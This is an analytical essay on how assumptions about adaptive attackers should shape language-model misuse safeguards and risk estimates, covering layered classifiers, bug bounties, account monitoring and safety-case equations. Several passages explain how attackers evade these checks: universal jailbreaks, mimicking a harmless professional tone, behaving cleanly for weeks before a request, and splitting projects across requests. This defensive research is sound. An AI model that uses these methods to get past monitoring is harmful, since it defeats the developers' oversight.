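A tester with budget *b* can achieve a bypass rate of at most *F*(*d*, *b*) against defense *d*. A defender can average this rate over budgets, weighting each budget by its probability *p*(*b*), to get Σ *p*(*b*) *F*(*d*, *b*). She could average over size limits in adversarial training in the same way. The white-box result is *F* at the largest budget.

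### Where few attackers adapt, and for how long

Adaptive attackers are probably rarest where they can't quickly learn whether an attempt worked, have little to gain and can easily go somewhere else. An intrusion detector inside a private network may face few of them, as may a filter that sits behind several others. A public mail filter probably faces more, because a spammer can open an account and send himself test messages. Payment systems probably do too, because an attacker learns immediately when a card is declined.

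The share can change quickly. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that, as late as November 3, 2026, experts had not seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. The two statements cover slightly different things, but they suggest that attackers can change their behavior a couple of months before public evidence shows it.

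A population of attackers can also adapt even if no individual attacker does. Suppose that every spammer in the two-route example sticks to his route out of habit, with 80% on route A, and that the defender tunes her filter to A. In the first month she misses 24% of the spam, as she expected. Suppose also that each spammer's mailings grow or shrink in proportion to how many messages he got through the month before. In the second month, two-thirds of the spam comes by route B and she misses 57% of the total. In the third, 94% comes by route B and she misses 76%, close to the 80% that a fully informed spammer achieves, although nobody has looked at her filter. Real spammers won't follow this rule exactly, but a defender who estimates *p*(*a*) before she deploys a filter should expect the filter to make the estimate out of date.

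## How should attacker models shape safeguards against language-model misuse?

Companies that offer language models to the public also face attackers who change their methods, and the possible harm is worse than unwanted mail. A few of their millions of users want help with breaking into computer networks or making a chemical weapon. Misuse safeguards stop or hinder these people. To design them, a company needs beliefs about who the attackers are, what they want and how hard they will try. Those beliefs amount to an attacker distribution, even if the company never writes down a probability.

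### Six layers around a model

Developers combine several safeguards so that each can catch what the others miss. The layers in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) are there to prevent the company's Claude models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

- Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests.
- Input and output classifiers, which are separate language models, read the conversation as it happens and block dangerous requests and answers.
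- Account monitoring uses more powerful classifiers, which can take longer, to find people who got past the first ones.
- Identity checks let staff examine an organization before they exempt it from the classifiers.
- A bug bounty pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a universal bypass (or "universal jailbreak"), a method that gets answers to most questions in a dangerous subject.
- Fast repair means changing the classifiers soon after somebody finds a bypass.

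Anthropic designed its safeguards with a particular attacker in mind, someone with a basic scientific education who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. Getting past the safeguards once wouldn't help this attacker much, so he needs a bypass that keeps working. Anthropic thinks he would most likely find one that someone else had made public. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker against a person who needs only a little guidance or who takes an approach to weapons that it hasn't focused on.

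In a public contest against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, which took each of them at least 33 hours and an average of 50. The classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to beat. But the contestants had an advantage over real attackers, because they received grades on their answers as they went.

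The top bounty comes to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. The company is in effect hiring adaptive attackers, and the bounty gives anyone who finds a bypass a reason to report it instead of selling it. The company also pays firms to watch black markets, and may raise the bounty if a bypass sells for more there.

To repair a bypass, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of it and retrains the classifiers on them. Building a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and testing it takes an hour or two, though deployment can take days. In an experiment with about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break the classifiers, training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. But the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the retrained classifier, so the 0.53% doesn't measure how often attackers who adapt to it would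 succeed. Tests with old attacks had also made many of the twelve language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke look stronger than they were. The retraining also raised the share of questions blocked in a set on advanced biology from 17.9% to 21.5%.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, have the same weights but different safeguards. Vetted partners who defend important software get Mythos 5, without the safeguards that would obstruct their work. Everyone else gets Fable 5, which has additional classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model or speed up the development of competing ones. For hacking, a small detector reads the model's internal activations and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which examines the conversation. Whether the request is blocked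 depends on both verdicts. On most interfaces, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead.

### What an attacker can find out

An attacker using a hosted model over the internet can read its published design, including most of what the last few paragraphs describe. He can also send many requests, and he gets immediate feedback because Fable 5 notifies users when it blocks one. He doesn't have the weights, which stay on the company's computers, or the classifiers and their thresholds. This is a gray-box attack, so he may still be able to train a substitute for the classifiers. Account monitoring is harder to study because, like the silent detector that Miller and colleagues favored, it doesn't alert him when it flags him, at least until the company closes his account.

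Keeping the weights hidden also depends on assumptions about attackers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk assessment, Anthropic protects its weights against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that use previously unknown attack methods. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without classifiers or monitoring.

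An attacker can download an open-weight model and run it on his own hardware, where the developer can't see his requests. He can also retrain it until it stops refusing.

| Layer | Attackers it mainly targets | What happens once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | People who ask openly | Users can train it away |
| Classifiers | People who rely on a public bypass | Users can leave them out |
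| Account monitoring | People who got past the classifiers or spread a project over many requests | The developer sees no requests |
| Identity checks | Impostors, and thieves of a trusted customer's access | Nobody has to ask for access |
| Bug bounty and fast repair | People who copy or buy a bypass | The developer can't fix copies that people already have |

A model's refusals may be weak even before anyone tampers with them. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not block work on exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or offensive hacking operations.

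### Which beliefs can a defender publish?

A defender can test each use of her attacker distribution by imagining that the attackers have read it. Some uses hold up well.

Attacker models can help a defender choose which harms to guard against. Suppose she thinks that people who want to make nerve agents are very rare but could kill thousands, so she builds a strong classifier for chemistry. Someone who wants a nerve agent gains nothing from knowing why she built it. He could switch to a harm that she guards less well, but only if it suits him about as well. Some spammers, for example, would rather keep sending text that mostly fails than send pictures. The defender should therefore be more careful with harms that are close substitutes, such as two ways of extorting money from the same company.

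She can also decide how much friction to impose. Suppose a share *p* of the requests in some category come from attackers, helping an attacker does harm *H*, and refusing a harmless user costs *C*. She should block the whole category if

*p* *H* > (1 − *p*) *C*

If the harm from helping with a malicious request (*H*) is 100,000 times the loss from refusing a legitimate one (*C*), the defender should block any category in which more than about one request in 100,000 is malicious. Knowing this rule doesn't help an attacker as long as she categorizes requests by the help they would give him, not by how he words them.

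Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that Fable 5's classifiers block because they are close to dangerous ones. An attacker who finds a small hole in the classifiers therefore usually gets help only with a request in this margin. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate one. Every model that Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests in ordinary programming.

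Safeguards can have a wide safety margin that blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months, and later rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses. A company can also monitor some requests rather than block them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a system that sorts hacking-related requests into ones to allow, monitor or block.

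Relaxing safeguards for some users is safe only if attackers can't easily join that group. Vetting an organization makes joining hard, but not every exemption involves such careful vetting. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors who rated or tested Claude models used them without the biological classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but often not well enough to stop even a less capable attacker. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it conceded that an attacker could probably have been hired.

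Some identity checks aren't available. When the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the restrictions ended.

Defenders also have limited human attention, and they can publish how they allocate it. Anthropic is developing a score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rank bypasses by urgency. The score considers how far a bypass takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The last two factors reflect the defender's beliefs about how many attackers could use the bypass, which go out of date as soon as somebody posts the method online.

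An attacker who knows what account reviewers look for can avoid it, so the defender can choose some accounts for review at random. If reviewers examine a random 2% of accounts each week, an attacker who stays for six months has a 41% chance of being reviewed, however harmless his account seems to the classifiers.

A safeguard that allows requests because their wording resembles a harmless user's will fail once attackers know about it. Suppose one request in 1,000 on a sensitive topic comes from an attacker, and that 40% of harmless users but only 2% of attackers write in a certain professional tone. Only about one in 20,000 requests in that tone is malicious, so the defender allows them. If all the attackers adopt the tone, the malicious share rises to about one in 400, which is 50 times the defender's estimate. Spammers use the same method when they add words typical of legitimate email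 to get past a filter. The attacker loses nothing by changing his tone, since he still gets the answer he wanted.

### One account in 10,000

Even a very accurate filter mostly flags harmless people if attackers are rare enough. Suppose 100 of a company's million accounts are malicious, and its filter flags 95% of the malicious accounts and 0.5% of the others. It then flags 95 malicious accounts and about 5,000 harmless ones. If attackers adapt so that the filter flags only 30% of their accounts, it flags 30 malicious accounts and still about 5,000 harmless ones.

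| | If the filter flags 95% of attackers | If attackers adapt and it flags 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts flagged | 95 | 30 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are malicious | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Malicious accounts not flagged | 5 | 70 |
| Share of unflagged accounts that are malicious | 1 in 199,000 | 1 in 14,000 |

If the company closed every flagged account, it would lose about 53 harmless customers for each attacker in the first case and 167 in the second. A flag therefore justifies a closer look or some added friction, but rarely a ban. The larger problem is that malicious accounts are 14 times as common among the unflagged as the company believes (last row), and nobody is looking at those accounts.

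The company could easily miss the change. The total number of flags falls from about 5,095 to 5,030, which is within the normal random variation between batches of accounts. Its reviewers would notice that they were finding 30 attackers instead of 95. But if the company still thinks that its filter catches 95% of attackers, it will conclude that their total number has fallen by two-thirds, to about 32, when it hasn't changed.

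Checking unflagged accounts at random would reveal the mistake only slowly. In a sample of 50,000, the company should expect to find three or four attackers, when it had expected an average of one for every four such samples. It would learn much more by asking 100 skilled people to misuse the model and counting how many the filter flags, since 30 would be obviously different from the expected 95. Anthropic planned something similar: running its monitoring on bug bounty participants to see how well it identified the ones who got past the classifiers.

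### What an account's history can show

A single flag leaves a lot of doubt about whether an account is misusing the model, but a company can also consider the account's history. It can update the odds with each piece of evidence, as a naive Bayes filter does with each word.

In the example, the odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 9,999. A flag is 190 times as likely for a malicious account as for a harmless one (95% against 0.5%), which gives the 1.9% in the table. Two flags on the same account usually aren't independent, because a security researcher whose work sets off the filter once will probably set it off again. If they were independent, a second flag would raise the probability to 78%. If the filter flags one in five of the harmless accounts it has flagged before, a second flag raises it only to about 8%.

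Harmless behavior is also evidence. Suppose malicious accounts do something suspicious in 30% of weeks and harmless ones in 1%. Each clean week multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. After ten clean weeks, the estimated probability that it is malicious has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 320,000. If the filter flags the account in week eleven, the estimate rises only to 0.06%. A company that reviews accounts above 0.5% would review a new account after one flag but not this one.

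An attacker who knows this can use the model normally for ten weeks before he asks for what he wants. The calculation above uses a fixed attacker model, in which malicious accounts misbehave at a constant rate, so the attacker benefits from waiting. The company can correct this by allowing for imitators. If half of all attackers behave exactly like harmless users at first, ten clean weeks multiply the odds that an account is malicious by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.031, or about 0.52. A flag then raises the estimate to about 1%, and the company reviews the account.

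If a share *s* of attackers imitates harmless users perfectly, a clean history of any length cannot lower the odds that a user is an attacker below *s* times their initial value. A company that thinks one attacker in ten does this should never let good behavior reduce its estimate of those odds more than tenfold. It could still be wrong about *s*, but the limit makes the mistake much less harmful.

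Incriminating evidence is harder for an attacker to avoid because he eventually has to ask for the help he wants. If he needs 40 answers and each request has an independent 10% chance of detection, the company has a 98.5% chance of detecting at least one. Repeated attempts helped the fraudster against the coin flip, but here they help the defender because the attacker needs dozens of successes. A universal bypass would remove this advantage, since the same trick could hide all 40 requests. This is one reason to look for such bypasses first.

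An attacker might also split a dangerous project into requests that look harmless separately. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests, and is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect such patterns. An attacker who knows the limit could spread his project over a longer period, though this would slow him down. Customers who chose the service because it kept no data may object.

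Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 to find which features distinguish the most dangerous ones. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The correlation was only 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of the score, and 0.27 between the number of hacking techniques and the score. The most dangerous users often looked ordinary by these measures. The strongest marker was asking for help with moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

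The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so more careful attackers may look different. The strongest marker, asking for help inside the network, is still useful to a defender because an attacker can't hide it as easily as he can change his tone. If he stops asking, the model stops helping him there, which achieves part of the safeguard's purpose. The population is also changing, with the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rising from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase.

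### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can avoid judging users' intent by making the model less capable of the dangerous task for every user. This is especially useful for open-weight models, because the safeguard is in the weights that people download.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by changing how it was trained. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this ability had grown as a side effect of more training. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and improves through feedback. It removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with the security content left in.

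The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. It had three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

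The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what the new model had gained over the old one. An attacker with the released version can still exploit most of these flaws, and may recover some of the lost performance by making more than three attempts. But a small reduction can matter if the attacker has other models to choose from. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. The cuts moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it, so on this test, at least, Moonshot avoided giving attackers a better model than they could already download.

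Disclosure doesn't weaken this safeguard the way it weakens a filter, because an attacker has no threshold to stay under and no harmless user to imitate. But it does tell him what is missing. He has the weights, so he can train the model on security material himself, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't cover a model retrained this way. The cuts' protection against a determined attacker therefore depends on how much data, computing power and skill he would need to reverse them.

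The cuts also affect everyone equally, so a volunteer checking old software for flaws loses as much help as a criminal does. With a hosted model, the developer can give vetted defenders the full version. A developer still needs an attacker distribution to decide whether the trade is worthwhile, but can decide once, before release, and publish the reasons. The trade is probably better for subjects that few people need and a model can do without. Hacking is a difficult case because the model learned much of it along with ordinary programming.

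## How should attacker models enter estimates of how much safeguards cut risk?

Misuse safeguards also hinder harmless users, so a company deciding whether a safeguard is worthwhile has to estimate how much harm it prevents. Companies usually measure a bypass rate instead, such as the share of harmful requests that get an answer in a test. To estimate harm from that rate, they need a model of the attackers, and the estimate can depend more on that model than on the test.

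### Five factors

Suppose a company sorts would-be misusers into types, such as novices and experts. If it deploys safeguard *d*, the harm it should expect in a year is

Σᵢ *N*ᵢ *t*ᵢ(*d*) *b*ᵢ(*d*) *s*ᵢ(*d*) *H*ᵢ

where, for each type *i*,

- *N*ᵢ is the number of people who would like to misuse the model,
- *t*ᵢ(*d*) is the chance that one of them tries,
- *b*ᵢ(*d*) is the chance that he gets past the safeguard if he tries (a bypass rate among attackers, not attempts),
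- *s*ᵢ(*d*) is the chance that he then manages to cause harm,
- *H*ᵢ is how much harm he causes if he does.

The company builds the safeguard to lower *b*, but the other factors can change too. Some people give up when they expect weeks of work, which lowers *t*. Others get past the safeguard but receive only some of the answers they need, which lowers *s*. Attacker types also affect one another. If an expert posts a working method online, *b* rises for novices who could not have found it themselves.

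The sum counts only harm that people do with this company's model. Someone who can't get past the safeguard may use a different model or proceed without AI. If their chance of success is then *s*′, blocking them prevents (*s* − *s*′)*H* of harm rather than *sH*. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI assesses "marginal risk", which depends on what other developers do, and that Google DeepMind expects its framework to protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

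### A thousand misusers

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and all of them would get its help if there were no safeguard. 950 of them are unskilled and would each do one unit of harm on average. The other 50 are skilled and would each do 20 units. The total is 1,950 units, and the skilled people would cause slightly more than half of it.

The company tests its safeguard with a fixed list of known attacks and reports that 2% of attackers get through. If that rate held for all attackers, harm would fall by 98%. But skilled misusers can design new attacks to get around the safeguard, and perhaps 90% of them succeed. Then one of them publishes his method, and half of the unskilled misusers copy it and get through every time.

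| Who gets through | Harm from the skilled | Harm from the unskilled | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (no safeguard) | 1,000 | 950 | 1,950 | |
| 2% of both groups | 20 | 19 | 39 | 98% |
| 90% of the skilled, 2% of the unskilled | 900 | 19 | 919 | 53% |
| The same, but half of the unskilled copy a working method | 900 | 484.5 | 1,384.5 | 29% |

In the third row, only 64 of the 1,000 misusers get through, which raises the bypass rate among attackers from 2% to 6.4%, but the harm is 24 times what the static test predicted. A company that multiplied 1,000 people by a 6.4% bypass rate and an average harm of 1.95 units each would expect 125 units. The correct figure is seven times as high, because the people who get through are mostly the ones who do the most harm.

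Copying is also hard to represent with an average. Suppose each of the 45 skilled misusers who get through has an independent 2% chance of publishing his method. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then 60%, and the expected reduction in risk is about 39%. But the actual reduction will be 53% if nobody publishes and 29% if somebody does.

Deterrence matters most for attackers who would otherwise get through. In the third row, if the safeguard persuades half of the unskilled attackers to give up, harm falls by less than ten units, because the safeguard was already blocking nearly all of them. If it persuades half of the skilled ones to give up for good, harm falls by 450 units and the overall reduction rises from 53% to 76%.

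Misusers blocked by the safeguard may switch to another model instead of giving up. Suppose a skilled misuser could do 80% as much harm with an open-weight model. If the static test is right and the safeguard blocks 98% of skilled misusers, those it blocks still do 784 units of harm elsewhere, and total harm falls by 58% instead of 98%. If 90% of skilled misusers bypass the safeguard, total harm falls by 49%. Adaptation now makes a difference of nine percentage points, compared with 45 when blocked misusers give up, because even a perfect safeguard would prevent only 20% of the harm skilled misusers do.

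### Safety cases for safeguards

Developers have started to organize such estimates into safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two forms for misuse. The developer argues either that the model can't help with the harmful task, or that it can but the safeguards around it are good enough.

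Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second form for a hypothetical developer. They measure a safeguard by how much time it costs an attacker. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks on a project that could cause large-scale harm. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* *D* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

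Here *a* is the number of projects per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after investing time *t*. A safeguard changes only *p*(*t*). If a novice makes *Q* requests per day and needs *E*(*r*) days to get *r* requests past the safeguard, then

*p*<sub>with safeguard</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>without safeguard</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

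The safeguard delays a novice's progress but doesn't otherwise change it. Suppose a project needs 40 answers and a novice can use two a day. He finishes in 20 days without a safeguard, or in 50 if evading the safeguard takes another 30 days. Suppose also that half of all novices would spend at least 20 days on the project, a fifth would spend at least 50, and one in 20 would spend the 100 days it takes without AI. If everyone who finishes succeeds, the safeguard lowers the success rate from 50% to 20%. Since 5% would have succeeded without AI, the safeguard lowers the harm that the model adds from 45 percentage points to 15, a reduction of two-thirds.

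The developer gets *E*(*r*) from a red team, a group of people who try to break the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want its members to be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, to know at least as much about the safeguards, and to earn large bonuses for bypassing them. They may search the internet for bypasses or buy them on black markets, and they keep working after the model's release. The developer fixes the bypasses they find but doesn't otherwise train the safeguards on their attempts, because the safeguards might then stop little besides the red team's methods.

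The bypass figure in this method therefore changes with the deployed defense, although the red team doesn't need white-box access. But most of the attacker model is fixed. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of projects per year stays the same, that each project is independent of the others, and that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Deterrence affects the estimate only through the time people are willing to spend. The sum excludes the 50 skilled misusers in the example above, because the developer has to argue separately that the AI model adds dangerous risk only by helping novices.

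Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when attackers share a universal bypass. The safeguards suddenly stop working against everyone, including people who are halfway through a project. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues note that a month would be too slow if a novice could cause large-scale harm within days.

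The three-month figure also assumes that the bypass doesn't attract new attackers, which seems optimistic because people who had dismissed the project as too much work might reconsider. Still, the simulation shows why the estimate should include how quickly the company blocks a bypass. In the 1,000-misuser example, the 29% reduction assumes that the copied method works all year. If the company blocks it after a month and harm is spread evenly over the year, the reduction is 51%, almost as large as if nobody had copied the method.

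Britain's AI Security Institute, which contributed to this work, had earlier published general guidance for developers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally including which attackers the developer has in mind.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with help from outsiders.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
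5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

A developer following these steps can get her bypass rate from a red team, an automated attack or a fixed set of old prompts, since the AI Security Institute accepts all three as evidence. Whether the rate reflects adaptation to the defense depends on which she chooses. The steps include reassessments because new bypasses appear over time, so she would learn about adaptation by retesting rather than predicting it. The guidance doesn't convert bypass rates into estimates of harm. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the Clymer safety case, describes that conversion as the main remaining problem. It also predicts that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will grow after a model's release, which makes a fixed number of projects per year a poor assumption.

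Clymer and colleagues call their equations a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but warn that a developer who makes only pessimistic assumptions will raise false alarms.

### Risk models without a measured bypass rate

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) instead start from the harm and work backward to the AI model. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the resulting damage. They estimate each factor first without AI and then with it. They aim to support concrete claims, such as that if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

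*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. Language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale. Current AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

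None of the four factors is a bypass rate. The experts' estimates depend on what a model can do, and a benchmark score doesn't change when the company puts a better classifier in front of the model. Murray and colleagues complain that nobody can currently tell how much a safeguard reduces risk because nobody measures the risk itself. Their models estimate the risk, but a company would still have to add the safeguard's effect.

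In Murray and colleagues' study, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. The simulated experts roughly matched the human ones on probabilities but often predicted much smaller increases in the quantities. Deterrence, switching and sharing all affect how many people attack and how often, so a company would need to estimate these quantities to model attackers' responses. The results suggest that this would be the hardest part. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

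Anterola and colleagues account for safeguards explicitly by multiplying the harm that AI adds by an "exposure scalar" for each way of releasing a model. The scalar is 1 for public access, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights. For a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, they estimate that public access would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

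Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these multipliers themselves, without citing sources. They assume that the multiplier varies by safeguard rather than deriving it from what attackers would do. Measuring it would require data on how often impostors pass identity checks, how often monitoring misses misuse, how often bypasses work, and how often thieves take over accounts. They suspect that some of this data isn't public.

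In the 1,000-misuser example, using a single multiplier for everybody can hide the harm that capable attackers still cause. About $50 billion of the estimated $68 billion in harm comes from low-skilled crime such as phishing, and $18 billion comes from more capable attackers. If vetting keeps out all of the first group and nine in ten of the second, overall exposure falls to 2.7% of the public level, but $1.8 billion of harm remains. To get below $1 billion, the company would have to keep out almost 95% of the capable attackers, who are the best at getting past vetting.

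### From 100 attempts to 1,000

A tester can rarely make as many attempts as a patient attacker with an automated script. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER, a method that uses a small number of attempts to predict the share of harmful requests for which at least one of a large number *N* of attempts succeeds.

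Counting how often each request succeeded in the test, and assuming the same rate for each later attempt, can underestimate the risk from requests that never succeeded. If an attack works on a request 0.5% of the time, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no success. She would then estimate the rate as zero and predict that the attack will never work on that request, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

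SABER avoids this by treating the success rates of all requests as draws from a beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. The tester chooses the parameters that best explain all her successes and failures together, which allows for rates that are low but not zero. For large *N*, the share of requests that have never succeeded is then approximately proportional to *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>. If she has made *n* attempts per request, her prediction for *N* attempts is

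1 − (1 − share broken after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>*α*</sup>

Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, and *α* is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests that have not succeeded, so 80% should have succeeded after 1,000 attempts and 90% after 10,000.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two language models and two automated judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious approach. In one test, an attack that changed letters and capitalization at random succeeded on 93% of requests within 1,000 attempts. SABER had predicted 89% and the obvious approach 77%. This attack did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a test with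 only one attempt would have ranked them incorrectly.

The method is useful for filling in *b* for persistent attackers, but its assumptions are strict:

- The attack, the model and the judge stay the same. The attacker learns nothing from his failures, and the company neither repairs the safeguard nor closes his account.
- Attempts on the same request are independent.
- No request is completely safe, because a beta distribution gives zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero. Enough attempts will break everything.
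- Real attackers ask for the same mix of things as the test.

An attacker who switches to a better method will do better than the curve predicts, and one who loses his account after 50 attempts will do worse. The mix of requests also matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that some categories of harm took up to five times as much computation to unlock as others in the same model.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate, because SABER treats each verdict as part of the random attempt. If a judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one once in 1,000 times, and these mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe model will seem to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts. A tester should have somebody read the answers the judge marked as harmful before she uses such a number in the risk equation. She also needs to work out how many answers a misuser needs and how many attempts he would make,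 since SABER gives a share of requests and *b* is a share of attackers.

### An older dispute about terrorists

Terrorism researchers argued about fixed attacker models long before language models had safeguards. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security began using event trees, a method from the nuclear industry, to assess the risk of biological attacks. An event tree splits a disaster into steps and gives each a probability. For example, experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose a particular pathogen.

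In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee of the US National Research Council objected to treating terrorists' choices like random equipment failures, because terrorists can respond to a defense. The committee recommended that the department not base decisions on its risk assessment until it had corrected the problems.

Suppose experts estimate a 70% chance that terrorists will use anthrax and a 30% chance that they will use another, equally deadly agent. The government buys a treatment that prevents 90% of anthrax deaths. If those probabilities stay fixed, expected deaths fall by 63%. But if the terrorists hear about the treatment and choose the other agent, expected deaths don't fall at all. Treating the probabilities as fixed is the same mistake as multiplying the harm from language models by a bypass rate from a static test.

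In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can give misleading attack probabilities, because attackers act on information the experts lack. Suppose a safeguard has ten possible weaknesses, each with an independent 10% chance of being real. An expert who says 10% for each is perfectly calibrated, but an attacker who can check all ten before choosing has a 65% chance of finding one that works. Brown and Cox recommended decisions that hold up under a range of attack probabilities.

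The ARA researchers agreed that attackers' choices respond to the defense, but they kept using probabilities. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (2012), Rios and Rios Insua model the attacker's response, which accounts for the anthrax example because the simulated terrorists would also switch agents. The same approach can address the second objection: the defender simulates which of the ten weaknesses are real, lets the simulated attacker check them, and arrives at 65% herself.

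She can do this only for weaknesses on her list, so Brown and Cox's worry about what attackers know still applies to ARA, though less than it does to fixed probabilities.

AI risk modelers are now borrowing from the same nuclear tradition. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 1975 reactor safety study and warn that it relies on analysts being able to specify most failures in advance. They drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what good AI risk modeling involves, although the European Union's code of practice requires "state of the art" methods. They also think current methods can't adjust their probability distributions as conditions change.

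### Reporting a bound beside the estimate

A company can respect both sides of this dispute by publishing two estimates. The first is the expected reduction in harm, which requires an assumption about how many attackers adapt. The second is an adaptive bound, the reduction if all capable attackers adapt as well as the best testers did. This bound doesn't depend on how common adaptation is, but it still depends on the assumed number of attackers and the harm they do.

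For the 1,000-misuser example, suppose the company thinks that a quarter of the skilled misusers will adapt and that nobody will share a method. It should then publish something like this:

| | Assumption | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 25% of the skilled adapt, nobody shares | 87% |
| Adaptive bound | All of the skilled adapt, nobody shares | 53% |
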